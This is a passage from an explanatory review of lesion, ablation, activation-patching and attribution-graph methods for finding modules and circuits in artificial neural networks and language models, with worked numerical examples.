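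Other standard methods were also misleading. How often some transistors switched on depended on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, as a visual neuron's firing might, but the ones Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting that brightness. Average activity in parts of the chip showed brain-like rhythms that explained little about how it processed information. Granger causality analysis, which tests whether past activity in one place helps to predict later activity in another, correctly detected that the registers (small stores for numbers) influence the accumulator, which holds results. In *Pitfall*, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. A method that summarises the activity of all the transistors as a few patterns recovered the chip's clock and the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. None of these analyses revealed the overall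 design, in which the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

A processor differs from a brain in ways that weaken the comparison. It is general-purpose and uses the same adders and registers for every program, so there was no reason to expect a part dedicated to one game. Jonas and Kording agree that the lesions would have been more informative if each task had required only one operation, but they doubt that neuroscientists can design such tasks for brains. Jonas and Kording also removed single transistors, whereas a stroke destroys whole regions. They concede that larger lesions might have separated some functions, such as graphics.

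Jonas and Kording don't accept that this would amount to understanding the chip. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) illustrates the difference with a thought experiment in which a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers hit with a hammer. She discovers that a working display depends on the video card, but she doesn't know how the card produces an image. Jonas and Kording recommend that neuroscientists test their methods on artificial systems they already understand, where they can check the answers.

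## Evidence from removing parts of artificial networks

Lesion experiments are much easier on artificial networks than on brains. Researchers can remove any weight, neuron or direction, measure the damage, restore the part exactly and try another. Choosing what to remove is the hard part, because even a small network has too many combinations of parts to test them all. The results depend heavily on whether researchers search among weights, neurons or subspaces.

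### Weight masks

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for modules among weights rather than neurons. They argue that neurons can act like wires, carrying signals for several computations, while the weights do the computing. They freeze a trained network's weights and train a mask of ones and zeros that keeps or removes each weight. The training rewards good performance on one subtask and penalises every weight kept, so the mask should keep only the weights that the subtask needs. Inverting the mask lesions the network by removing those weights and keeping the rest.

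In the XOR network from the first section, a mask for AND would keep three connections: the two into h2 and the one from h2 to the AND output. A mask for XOR would keep six, including the same two into h2. Inverting either mask removes these shared connections and so damages both functions. Removing all the weights that one function uses leaves another function intact only if the two share no weights.

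Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, with an extra input specifying the operation. They trained other networks to compute two sums, a+b and c+d, with separate inputs and outputs for each. They used feedforward networks and LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network. Before the lesions, every network had almost perfect accuracy, compared with about 1% for guessing.

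| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on that task | Accuracy on the other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Addition | 13% | 69% |
| Feedforward | Multiplication | 17% | 20% |
| LSTM | Addition | 2% | 6% |
| LSTM | Multiplication | 2% | 1% |
| Feedforward | a+b | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | c+d | 21% | 92% |
| LSTM | a+b | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | c+d | 2% | 99% |

In the feedforward network, removing the addition weights left much of its multiplication ability intact, but removing the multiplication weights, which were about 3.8 times as numerous, ruined both abilities. This is a single dissociation. The two sums show a clear double dissociation even though both are addition, because the networks had learned the operation twice. A double dissociation can therefore show that two abilities depend on different weights without showing that they involve different computations.

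Csordás and colleagues conclude that whether tasks share weights depends more on where their inputs and outputs are than on how similar the tasks are. To check that the masks could detect sharing, they edited a network so that both sums reached its hidden layers in the same form. The two masks then overlapped almost completely in those layers.

Spare capacity makes removal experiments harder to interpret. When the researchers removed one sum's weights only from the hidden layers, the networks still got about 90% of both sums right. The hidden layers apparently contained several subnetworks that could each do the work. An experimenter who removed one at a time might conclude that none of them mattered. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* cites research showing that single lesions can be insufficient to establish cause, even when they produce a double dissociation.

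The lack of reuse also appeared in a task of translating commands such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP". After training networks on all kinds of command, Csordás and colleagues trained masks on a set in which "jump" never appeared with other words. The subnetworks left by the masks did badly on combinations with "jump", although the same rules applied to the other verbs. The networks therefore had weights for particular combinations, which a network that applied a general rule for "twice" wouldn't need.

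In image classifiers, the researchers trained masks on nine of ten classes of photograph to remove the weights that only the tenth needed. Accuracy on the omitted class fell by 40 to 60% in a small convolutional network and by almost 100% in a network with 110 layers, while accuracy on the other classes changed little. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the small network mistook aeroplanes for birds and ships, which are also often photographed against blue backgrounds. Hod and colleagues had not found this selectivity when they removed clusters of neurons. The two results are compatible because a mask is trained to find the weights for a chosen class, whereas Hod's clusters contained whole neurons and were formed without reference to any class.

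### Dividing a single decision into parts

A network might also divide one decision into steps. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) tested this in *Break It Down* with puzzles in which a network had to pick the odd one out of four images. In one version, three images showed a shape that was inside another and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. A network could solve the puzzle with one detector for "inside" and another for "touching", or with a single template for the combination.

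Michael Lepori and his colleagues trained a mask to keep the weights that detect "inside" and ignore contact. They then tested the masked subnetwork and the rest of the network on two kinds of puzzle. The odd image broke only the "inside" part of the rule in one kind and only the "touching" part in the other. If the network has two detectors, the masked subnetwork should do better on the "inside" puzzles and the rest of the network on the "touching" puzzles. If it has only a template, neither should do better on one kind than the other.

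The researchers found the pattern expected of separate detectors in most of their tests of ResNet50, an image network, and BERT-Small, a small language model that judged whether subjects and verbs agreed. The intact models were over 99% accurate. Some results were mixed, as in ResNet50 models trained on a rule about number and contact, where a small subnetwork detected contact but detection of number was more spread out.

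Masks can also find useful subnetworks in untrained networks, so the search may create some of the function it appears to discover. Lepori and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure on randomly initialised models. Three of the ResNet50 results, including the one for number, did not differ significantly from those of the random models, but the remaining results did. BERT-Small divided the task more reliably if it had first been trained on ordinary text, but earlier training made no clear difference to the image models.

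This result is more encouraging than the work on addition. Lepori's team showed that a network can keep two parts of one decision separate, but they did not test whether it would reuse the same "inside" detector in another task. Csordás and colleagues tested for reuse and found it missing.

Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026) found far more sharing between tasks in *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*. They trained masks on a network that steers a simulated underwater vehicle towards whichever species an extra input specifies. Only about 1.5% of the weights distinguished one task from another, and about 85% of these connected the extra input to the next layer. This fits the earlier finding about inputs and outputs, because the tasks used the same sensors and controls. But the full network had not learned the underwater tasks very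 well and performed about equally on all of them, so there may have been little specialisation to find.

### Units selective for faces or language

Researchers can also look for specialised artificial neurons by measuring responses, as neuroscientists do in brains, but a strong response doesn't establish a neuron's function in either case. *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks* (Song, Baek and colleagues, 2020) reports neurons that responded more strongly to faces than to 15 other classes of image in a version of AlexNet whose weights had been shuffled at random, so the network had no learned ability to recognise people.

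In 2022 Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained separate networks with the same design on faces and on objects. *A tale of two lexica* reports that each network did worse than the other on the task it wasn't trained for. Dobs and her colleagues then trained a single network on both tasks and removed the units that mattered most for each. Removing the units for faces damaged face recognition much more than object recognition, and removing the units for objects did the opposite. The network's design did not require it to separate the tasks. Other categories also separated to varying degrees, so the tendency is not unique to faces. The result suggests that the human face area could result from learning to do both tasks well, though it can't show that the area arose this way.

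Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the neuroscientists' test for language areas to 18 language models in 2024. The test compares responses to sentences and to lists of non-words, and they selected the units whose responses differed most. Removing these units severely damaged the models' performance on language tasks, while removing the same number of random units did not. The selected units also predicted activity in the human language network better than random units did. Using similar tests for reasoning and for understanding other people, the researchers found specialised units in some models but not in others.

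These lesions show that the models need the selected units for language. It is harder to establish whether the units serve only language, because a language model also receives arithmetic and logic problems as text. Researchers can give people with severe aphasia a page of sums, but there is no obvious equivalent for a language model.

### Networks trained on many tasks

Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues avoided this problem in 2019 by training small recurrent networks on 20 simple tasks like those neuroscientists give to monkeys. The networks received directions and signal strengths instead of text. The tasks included responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, choosing the stronger of two stimuli, and remembering a stimulus during a delay.

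Whether neurons formed specialised groups depended on their activation function. Softplus is a smoothed version of ReLU whose output is always positive, while tanh gives values between −1 and 1. In softplus networks, groups of neurons specialised in particular sets of tasks, and removing a group mainly impaired performance on that group's tasks. In tanh networks, most neurons took part in many tasks and there were no clear groups.

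In 2024 Laura Driscoll, Krishna Shenoy and David Sussillo found that such networks have patterns of activity that each carry out one step of a task, and that the networks reuse a pattern wherever its step is needed. For example, several tasks that involve remembering a direction used the same ring attractor, the mechanism behind the fly's compass. When activations had to be positive, each pattern depended on a cluster of neurons, and removing a cluster damaged the tasks that used its pattern. So networks can learn to reuse a computation, at least when the tasks share inputs and outputs. Driscoll and her colleagues suspected that tanh networks have a similar organisation that doesn't line up with individual neurons.

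### Modules that are not made of neurons

A network with two neurons shows how this is possible. Suppose that one task needs the quantity a, another needs b, and the neurons carry mixtures of the two:

n1 = a + b

n2 = a − b

Later layers recover a as (n1 + n2)/2 and b as (n1 − n2)/2. If a is 3 and b is 1, then n1 is 4 and n2 is 2.

| Part removed | n1, n2 afterwards | Recovered a | Recovered b |
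|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4, 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Neuron n1 | 0, 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Neuron n2 | 4, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Direction (1,1) | 1, −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Direction (1,−1) | 3, 3 | 3 | 0 |

Removing either neuron corrupts both quantities. Subtracting the part of the activity that lies along one direction eliminates one quantity and leaves the other intact. The two directions are at right angles, so rotating the axes is enough to separate the tasks.

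Rotation is not always enough to separate two variables. Suppose two neurons have activations n1 = a + b and n2 = b, and later layers recover a as n1 − n2 and b as n2. Removing a without changing b means moving the activations along (1,0), while removing b without changing a means moving them along (1,1). These directions are 45 degrees apart, and rotation preserves angles, so it cannot line up both with the axes. A general linear map can, by replacing the activations with n1 − n2 and n2, which equal a and b. One can then set either value to zero and convert the result back into neuron activations.

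Saha and colleagues (2026) designed a test that covers these three possibilities. They divide a network's activity into a part for task A, a part for task B and a remainder. The parts may consist of whole neurons, of axes after a rotation, or of axes after any reversible linear map that does not stretch some directions too much more than others. Each option includes the previous one as a special case. An optimisation procedure chooses the parts so that each task's part contains enough information for that task. The researchers then remove each part at every step while the network runs, and measure accuracy on new trials.

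They summarise the damage in a double-dissociation index:

index = smaller intended loss of accuracy − larger unintended loss

If the result is negative, the index is 0. Saha and colleagues give an example from ten tanh networks that had to report either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a signal. When a general linear map defined the parts, removing the motion part lowered average accuracy on motion from 87% to 51% and on colour from 87% to 84%. Removing the colour part lowered accuracy on colour to 56% and on motion to 85%. Before rounding, the smaller intended loss was 0.314 and the larger unintended loss was 0.036, so the index is about 0.28. Guessing gives 50% accuracy in this task, so the index could not be much above 0.37. Dividing the networks by neuron or by rotation gave indices close to 0.

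They also retrained a 256-neuron network like Yang's on 11 tasks and tried to separate responding in the opposite direction from choosing the stronger stimulus. These two tasks share no computation.

| How the parts were defined | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| By neuron | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| By rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| By general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The softplus network is modular by any of these definitions. In the tanh network, lesioning neurons reveals no double dissociation, but lesioning subspaces reveals a clear one. This supports Driscoll and her colleagues' suspicion. General linear maps include all rotations, so the best map must do at least as well as the best rotation. The softplus score of 0.70 therefore also shows that the search does not always find the best division.

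### Whether a flexible map could create the separation

Saha and colleagues optimised a general linear map to separate two tasks. Because such a map has many adjustable numbers, it might divide any network in two, even one that was not modular. The researchers ran several controls to test this.

In the motion and colour networks, learned maps had an average index of 0.261. Random maps that stretched activity by exactly the same amounts averaged 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.010, so flexibility alone does not produce a high index. The procedure also failed, as it should, for tasks that overlap heavily. These pairs matched choosing the stronger of two stimuli with making the same choice either after a delay or while ignoring other stimuli. Even with the most favourable settings, their index never exceeded 0.052 in softplus networks or 0.002 in tanh networks.

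The method favours positive results, because during training the researchers repeatedly estimated how well the current map separated the tasks and kept the best version. But this can't explain the main finding, because when they used the same procedure to search for the best division of the tanh network into whole neurons, the index reached only 0.08.

The motion and colour networks also illustrate why removing a direction is a stronger test of whether a network needs it than reading information from it. Saha and colleagues found one direction that accounted for about 77% of the variation in the strength of the motion signal, and another that accounted for about 76% for the colour signal. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Only removing larger subspaces affected the networks' decisions.

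### Style, content, syntax and meaning

The evidence from larger models is weaker. Saha and colleagues tested image and language models by retrieval. For example, they took an image and checked whether the most similar images within a subspace shared its content or its style. They never removed a subspace to see which abilities failed, and they describe such a behavioural test as a natural next step. In their abstract, however, they write that content and style in image models, and syntax and meaning in language models, separate "under subspace ablation".

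The image experiments used photographs repainted in the styles of different artworks. The test set combined 100 photographs with 100 styles, so every image had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style. With a general linear map on Swin-Base, an image transformer, an image's nearest neighbours in the style subspace shared its style 16 times as often as its nearest neighbours in the content subspace. The corresponding ratio for content was 5.3. Rotation gave ratios of 7.2 for style and 2.6 for content, while dividing the neurons into two groups gave 1.1 and 1.0, which is almost no separation. Most other network designs showed the same trend, but the ResNet family did not.

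For language, the researchers used a model to write 70 paraphrases of each test sentence and 70 sentences with the same grammatical structure but different words. They scored how much better each subspace was than the other at finding its own kind of match, where 0 means no advantage and 1 means that the other subspace never found one. In GPT-2 XL, dividing by neuron scored 0 for both syntax and meaning. Rotation scored 0.85 for syntax and 0.48 for meaning, and a general linear map scored 0.95 and 0.79. (The main text attributes its table of language results to GPT-2 XL, but the caption names Pythia 410M. The appendix shows that the caption is right, and the figures given here are the appendix's values for GPT-2 XL.)

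The controls for images also supported the method. Shuffling the labels for content and style removed the separation. As expected, the method could not separate an image's exact content from its category, because knowing that an image shows a particular handwritten 7 includes knowing that it shows a 7.

These results show that the models contain separable information about style and content, or syntax and meaning, but not that they process the two separately. The experiment on motion and colour showed that a network can contain information along a direction without depending on it, and retrieval doesn't test for that dependence. The maps add to the uncertainty because they can stretch a faint signal until it dominates the distances that determine nearest neighbours. Some of the image maps stretched certain directions about 10,000 times as much as others, although the separation also appeared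 with maps that stretched directions much more evenly.

The human language network may separate syntax and meaning into different subspaces, but here too, only an experiment that disrupts those subspaces could confirm it.

### Parts that many tasks need

Separable tasks can still depend on a common resource. In the motion and colour networks, removing the part that belonged to neither task lowered accuracy on both tasks from 87% to about 72%. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported a shared workspace in language models, which is further evidence that integration exists alongside specialisation.

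In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the most extreme dependence on shared parts. They looked for "keystone neurons", a small set whose loss damages everything a language model does. They define a neuron as one row or column of any weight matrix, including those in attention heads, so the term covers more than the MLP neurons described earlier. They gave each model four prompts, covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and several languages, and ranked the neurons that were highly active for all four. They then removed increasing numbers of these neurons, starting with the highest ranked, until the model failed.

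Llama-3.1-8B failed after losing 30 of its 1,245,184 neurons. In the version trained to follow instructions, removing 90 neurons reduced accuracy on four standard tests from 50–79% to zero. Removing 90 random neurons changed each score by at most about two percentage points. The choice of prompts had little effect on which neurons Ji and colleagues identified. The sets they found using five separate groups of prompts overlapped by 74 to 97% on average for a given model.

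Replacing the keystone neurons' activations with their average values instead of zero also made the model fail completely. The model therefore depends on these neurons varying from one token to the next, even though their activity is unusually steady.

A model can fail these tests and still keep some of its abilities. Qwen3-8B also scored zero on all four tests without its keystone neurons, but its perplexity on ordinary web text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose only from 15.7 to 19.5. Removing random neurons raised it to 17.2. One of the tests is multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, which could happen without it losing its knowledge. In the instruction-following Llama model, by contrast, perplexity rose from 12 to 522, so its basic ability to predict text had collapsed.

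Keystone neurons resemble the transistors that each stopped all three games when Jonas and Kording disabled them. They can also mislead other lesion experiments. If a set of supposed "language units" or "arithmetic units" happens to include a few keystone neurons, removing the set will damage the chosen ability. Random sets of the same size will almost never include enough keystone neurons to reveal the problem, so researchers can detect it only by also testing abilities that the lesion should spare.

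## Tracing the circuit behind one behaviour of a language model

Removing a component shows whether a model needs it, but not what information it supplies or which other components use that information. To find out, interpretability researchers usually pick one narrow behaviour, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence, and trace how information passes from the prompt to the answer.

### Patching between two prompts

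Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in one respect. For example, the clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives a corrupted prompt, whose answer is "John". Researchers score each run by the model's logit for "Mary" minus its logit for "John". A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities.

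Suppose the score is 4 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one. A researcher reruns the corrupted prompt but overwrites one attention head's output with its value from the clean run. If the score rises to 1.5, patching that head alone restores half the difference. Patching a component that does the same thing on both prompts, such as one that registers that a name should come next, has no effect. Patching therefore explains only the difference in score between the two prompts, so the choice of corrupted prompt determines what the researcher can find.

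Copying in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, can give a different result. If either of two heads is enough to produce "Mary", restoring one of them brings the score back, but corrupting only one changes nothing. If both heads are necessary, corrupting one ruins the score, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

To test a whole circuit, researchers give its connections their clean values and all other connections their corrupted values. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, calculate faithfulness as:

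faithfulness = (circuit score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

If the circuit scores 3 in the example, its faithfulness is (3 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.8. Faithfulness is 0 for a circuit that restores nothing and 1 for one that restores everything. It can exceed 1 because some components work against the right answer. A circuit that leaves them out might score 5, which gives a faithfulness of 1.2.

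### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

The sentence about Mary and John comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the study that established this approach. The researchers investigated how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, identifies the indirect object of such sentences. Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

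Kevin Wang and his colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching. Unlike ordinary patching, which changes everything that depends on a head, path patching changes only the head's effect on a chosen target along routes that bypass other heads. They first found the heads that directly affect the final scores, then the heads that affect those, and so on. They took the replacement activations from sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names, so no name was repeated.

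They found 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes. The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John.

| Class of head | Where it attends in the example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | From "went" to the first "John" | Records at "went" that the word before was "John" |
| Induction | From the second "John" to "went" | Signals that "John" is a repeat, and where it first appeared |
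| Duplicate-token | From the second "John" to the first | Provides the same signal more directly |
| S-inhibition | From the final "to" to the second "John" | Uses the signal to turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | From the final "to" to "Mary" | Copies "Mary", which raises its score |
| Negative name mover | From the final "to" to "Mary" | Lowers the score of "Mary" |
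| Backup name mover | Varies | Takes over the copying if the name movers fail |

Induction heads usually raise the score of whichever word followed the current word earlier in the text. In this circuit, their output mainly indicates the position of the repeated name. When the team patched the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads to indicate a different position, the logit difference fell almost as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect.

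The purpose of the negative name movers is less clear. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would limit its loss when it is wrong.

### Completeness and minimality

When researchers replaced every other head's output with an average, the 26 heads came within 0.46 of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, which amounts to 87% of its performance. But a much smaller circuit without the backup or negative heads came even closer, so a high score doesn't show that a circuit includes everything the model uses.

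When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers in GPT-2, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads began to copy the name. The researchers suspect that GPT-2 learned this redundancy because of dropout during training, but they did not test this.

They therefore added a test of completeness, which compares the circuit with the full model after the same heads have been removed from both. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, each of which scores 3 by itself. A researcher who finds only the first has a perfectly faithful circuit. Removing that circuit's heads from both leaves the model with a score of 3 and the proposed circuit with 0, which reveals the omission. The 26-head circuit passed this test when the team removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09 between the circuit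 and the model, almost as large as the original logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete in ways they could not explain.

The minimality test checks whether the circuit contains unnecessary heads. A head passes if removing it changes the score, either on its own or after other heads have been removed. A backup head, for example, affects the score only once the name movers have been removed. Every head passed, though removing some of them changed the score by only about 1% of its original value.

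Because the circuit relies on detecting repeated names, repeating both names should cause more errors. When "Mary had a good day" was added before the part where John gives away the milk, GPT-2 ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. Adding a sentence about John instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit. They also studied only attention heads, although the model can't do the task without its later MLP layers.

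### Automating the search

*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) describes GPT-2 small as a graph with 158 nodes: 144 attention heads, 12 MLP layers, the input and the output. The graph has about 32,000 edges because every node can affect every later one through the residual stream, and a head's queries, keys and values count as separate inputs. Testing every edge by hand for each new behaviour would be impractical.

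In 2023 Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the search with ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It patches one edge at a time with its corrupted value and permanently removes the edge if the model's output barely changes. Every decision rests on a real intervention, but the program has to run the model tens of thousands of times, and its result can depend on the order of the tests. If two edges are interchangeable, the program removes whichever it tests first, then keeps the other because removing both would change the output.

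Edge attribution patching is much faster because it estimates the effects of all the edges together. For each edge, it multiplies the difference between the clean and corrupted activations by the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes for a small change in the activation. This takes only a few passes through the model, but it assumes that the rate stays constant between the two activations.

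That assumption can make the method miss an important edge. Suppose an activation is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted one, and the score rises one-for-one with the activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. Corrupting the edge lowers the score by 1, but the gradient at 3 is 0, so the estimated effect is 0. The variant with integrated gradients, EAP-IG, averages the gradient at several points between the two runs. At activations of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the gradients are 1, 0 and 0, which average 1/3. Multiplying by 3 gives the correct effect of 1. EAP-IG needs more passes than the simpler method and is still an approximation, so researchers check the resulting circuit with real patching.

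All these methods start again for each behaviour. Khadka trained one program to prune circuits for 12 behaviours, first using EAP-IG to narrow each graph to 3,000 edges. The program then found circuits for seven new behaviours without further training. For the six that researchers had already studied, it recovered 42 of the 44 components they had named. Its circuits were larger than those from a separate search for each behaviour, and finding them took more computation. As with the other methods, researchers still have to work out what each component does.

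### Do different tasks use the same components?

Different behaviours can share parts of a circuit, so researchers may not have to study each one separately. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Jack Merullo and his colleagues first found the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 medium, a larger relative of the model that Wang's team studied. They then traced the circuit this model uses to name the colour of one object from a list of coloured objects. About 78% of the attention heads in the two circuits were the same, and they had largely the same functions in both.

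Both tasks require the model to select a word from the prompt and repeat it, so the overlap may not extend to less similar tasks. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) raises a similar problem with its own experiments. Heads selected using symbolic prompts also affected answers to prompts in ordinary language, but both tasks required a "yes" or "no" answer, and the heads might have helped only to produce it. The paper warns against assuming that heads will or won't be reused in a new setting.

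Punzo and colleagues looked for circuits that handle a broader concept, animacy, in four models. "The victim was examined by the" should continue with a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" can continue with a thing or an event. They scored each model by its average logit for more than 400 nouns naming people minus its average logit for a similar number naming things and events. All four models showed the expected preference on both sentences in about half of the pairs, compared with a quarter expected from guessing. The researchers used only these successful pairs to find the circuits.

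Qwen 3 4B reached a faithfulness of 85% with 1.74% of its edges, but GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B needed between 7% and 13%. Random sets of edges of the same size restored almost nothing. MLP layers mattered much more than attention heads, which suggests that a study of heads alone would have missed most of this mechanism. The circuits transferred only partially to related tests of animacy, and how well they did so depended on the model and the test. Punzo and colleagues therefore don't regard them as general animacy circuits.

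A head's name may also be too narrow. A head can behave very differently on varied text than on a specific dataset, according to an article in Anthropic's online journal Transformer Circuits Thread about HeadVis, a tool for examining attention heads. A "name mover" in sentences about Mary and John may have other functions in other text.

### Replacing neurons with features

In these circuits, a whole MLP layer counts as one component, although it contains thousands of neurons. *Circuit Tracing*, which Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025, uses features instead. These come from a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to imitate the model's MLP layers. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones. Training penalises inaccurate imitation and too many active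 features. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token.

Substituting the transcoder for the MLP layers gives a replacement model. In tests on a smaller, 18-layer model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half the prompts. The test was fairly hard because the team had excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident. Even so, the replacement is too inaccurate to use in place of the original in general.

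The researchers therefore make a local replacement model for each prompt. They add error terms to correct the transcoder's errors. They also freeze the attention patterns at their values from the original run, along with the scaling factors that control the size of the residual stream. The local model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The method guarantees this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

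Freezing these parts makes the influence of one feature on another simple to calculate:

edge = activation of the source feature × weight from source to target

An attribution graph shows the active features, tokens, error terms and possible outputs, with edges between them. Each edge's value is the source's activation multiplied by its weight to the target, so a source with an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 adds 3 to the target's input. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges, and the feature becomes active if this sum exceeds a threshold.

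Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program prunes the graph. It ignores the signs of the edges and rescales them so that each node's inputs add up to 1. If feature A then supplies 0.5 of feature B's input, and B supplies 0.4 of the output node's input, A's influence on the output through B is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The program adds up the influence along all such paths and keeps the most influential nodes and edges. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes while reducing the explained behaviour by 20%. Researchers then label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

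Letting features write to several layers shortens the paths in these graphs. For one prompt about capital cities, the average path length was 2.3, compared with 3.7 when each layer had a separate transcoder. But a shorter path may leave out steps that the original model takes. On another prompt, the separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly activating each other, but the cross-layer version did not show this.

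A graph describes the replacement model, so researchers test its predictions on the original model. They suppress a group of features, usually by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activation, and check whether the expected features and outputs change. Some checks are trivial because the procedure holds part of the network fixed, which guarantees agreement in that part. Changes in the model's final answer are stronger evidence. Across many pairs of features, the predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature on the second. Predictions were much less accurate for effects many layers later.

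### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model completes one of their prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It could have worked out the state first, or learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate others that promote the names of capitals in general. The Texas and capital features together activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that doesn't pass through Texas.

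Jack Lindsey and his colleagues tested this by suppressing one group at a time. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas ones but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital instead, the model gave an answer that was not a capital.

For the strongest test, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and recorded the features for California. They then ran the Dallas prompt again, suppressing the Texas features and activating the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The model must therefore be able to use the state as an intermediate step, since a direct association between Dallas and Austin could not produce that answer. The test doesn't measure how much that direct association contributed to the original answer.

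### How the model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two pathways, rather than carrying the 1 as people learn to do at school. In the first, which estimates the size of the answer, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. In the second, which finds the last digit, a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 activates features for sums ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

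The feature for "6 plus 9" works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and the model needs such intermediate features for the same reason that a single unit can't compute XOR. Suppose one feature tried to detect every pair of numbers that adds up to 5. Its input would be a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, so:

input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

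If the threshold is zero and both inputs on the left exceed it, at least one on the right must exceed it too, so the feature will respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 by mistake. A layer of features for narrower combinations avoids this.

Suppressing the feature for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had kept the tens digit and added 9 to itself. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school, which did not match the mechanism they had found.

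The model uses the same "6 plus 9" feature in other contexts. It was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The journal began in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the "9 plus 9" feature, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is more specific evidence of reuse than shared attention heads, because the researchers knew what the feature computed and could predict how changing it would affect a different task.

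### When attribution graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even these explain only a small part of what the model does.

Error terms cause some of the failures. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware hidden in scrambled text. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, which have no interpretation and no inputs, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal. Graphs also omit inactive features, even though their inactivity can affect the output. For example, the model has features that promote saying it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain a wrong answer about an unfamiliar person, researchers may need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive.

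The most serious omission is attention. With attention frozen, a graph can show what information a head moved from a token but not why the head attended to it. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but not to the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which an induction head uses to find "Sally". *Circuit Tracing* concedes that earlier methods explained this case better. In a multiple-choice question, the graph likewise traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt without explaining how the model identified the right option.

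### Adding attention to the graphs

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in much of this gap. Once the researchers have expressed the receiving and supplying tokens as sums of features, they can divide a head's attention score into one term for every pair:

term = activation of receiving feature × activation of supplying feature × weight for that pair

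The terms, constants and errors add up to the score. With 200 active features on each token, there are 40,000 pairs, so the researchers look at the largest. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph. To make this manageable, they replace the transcoder with sparse autoencoders at every layer, which describe the MLP layers less exactly.

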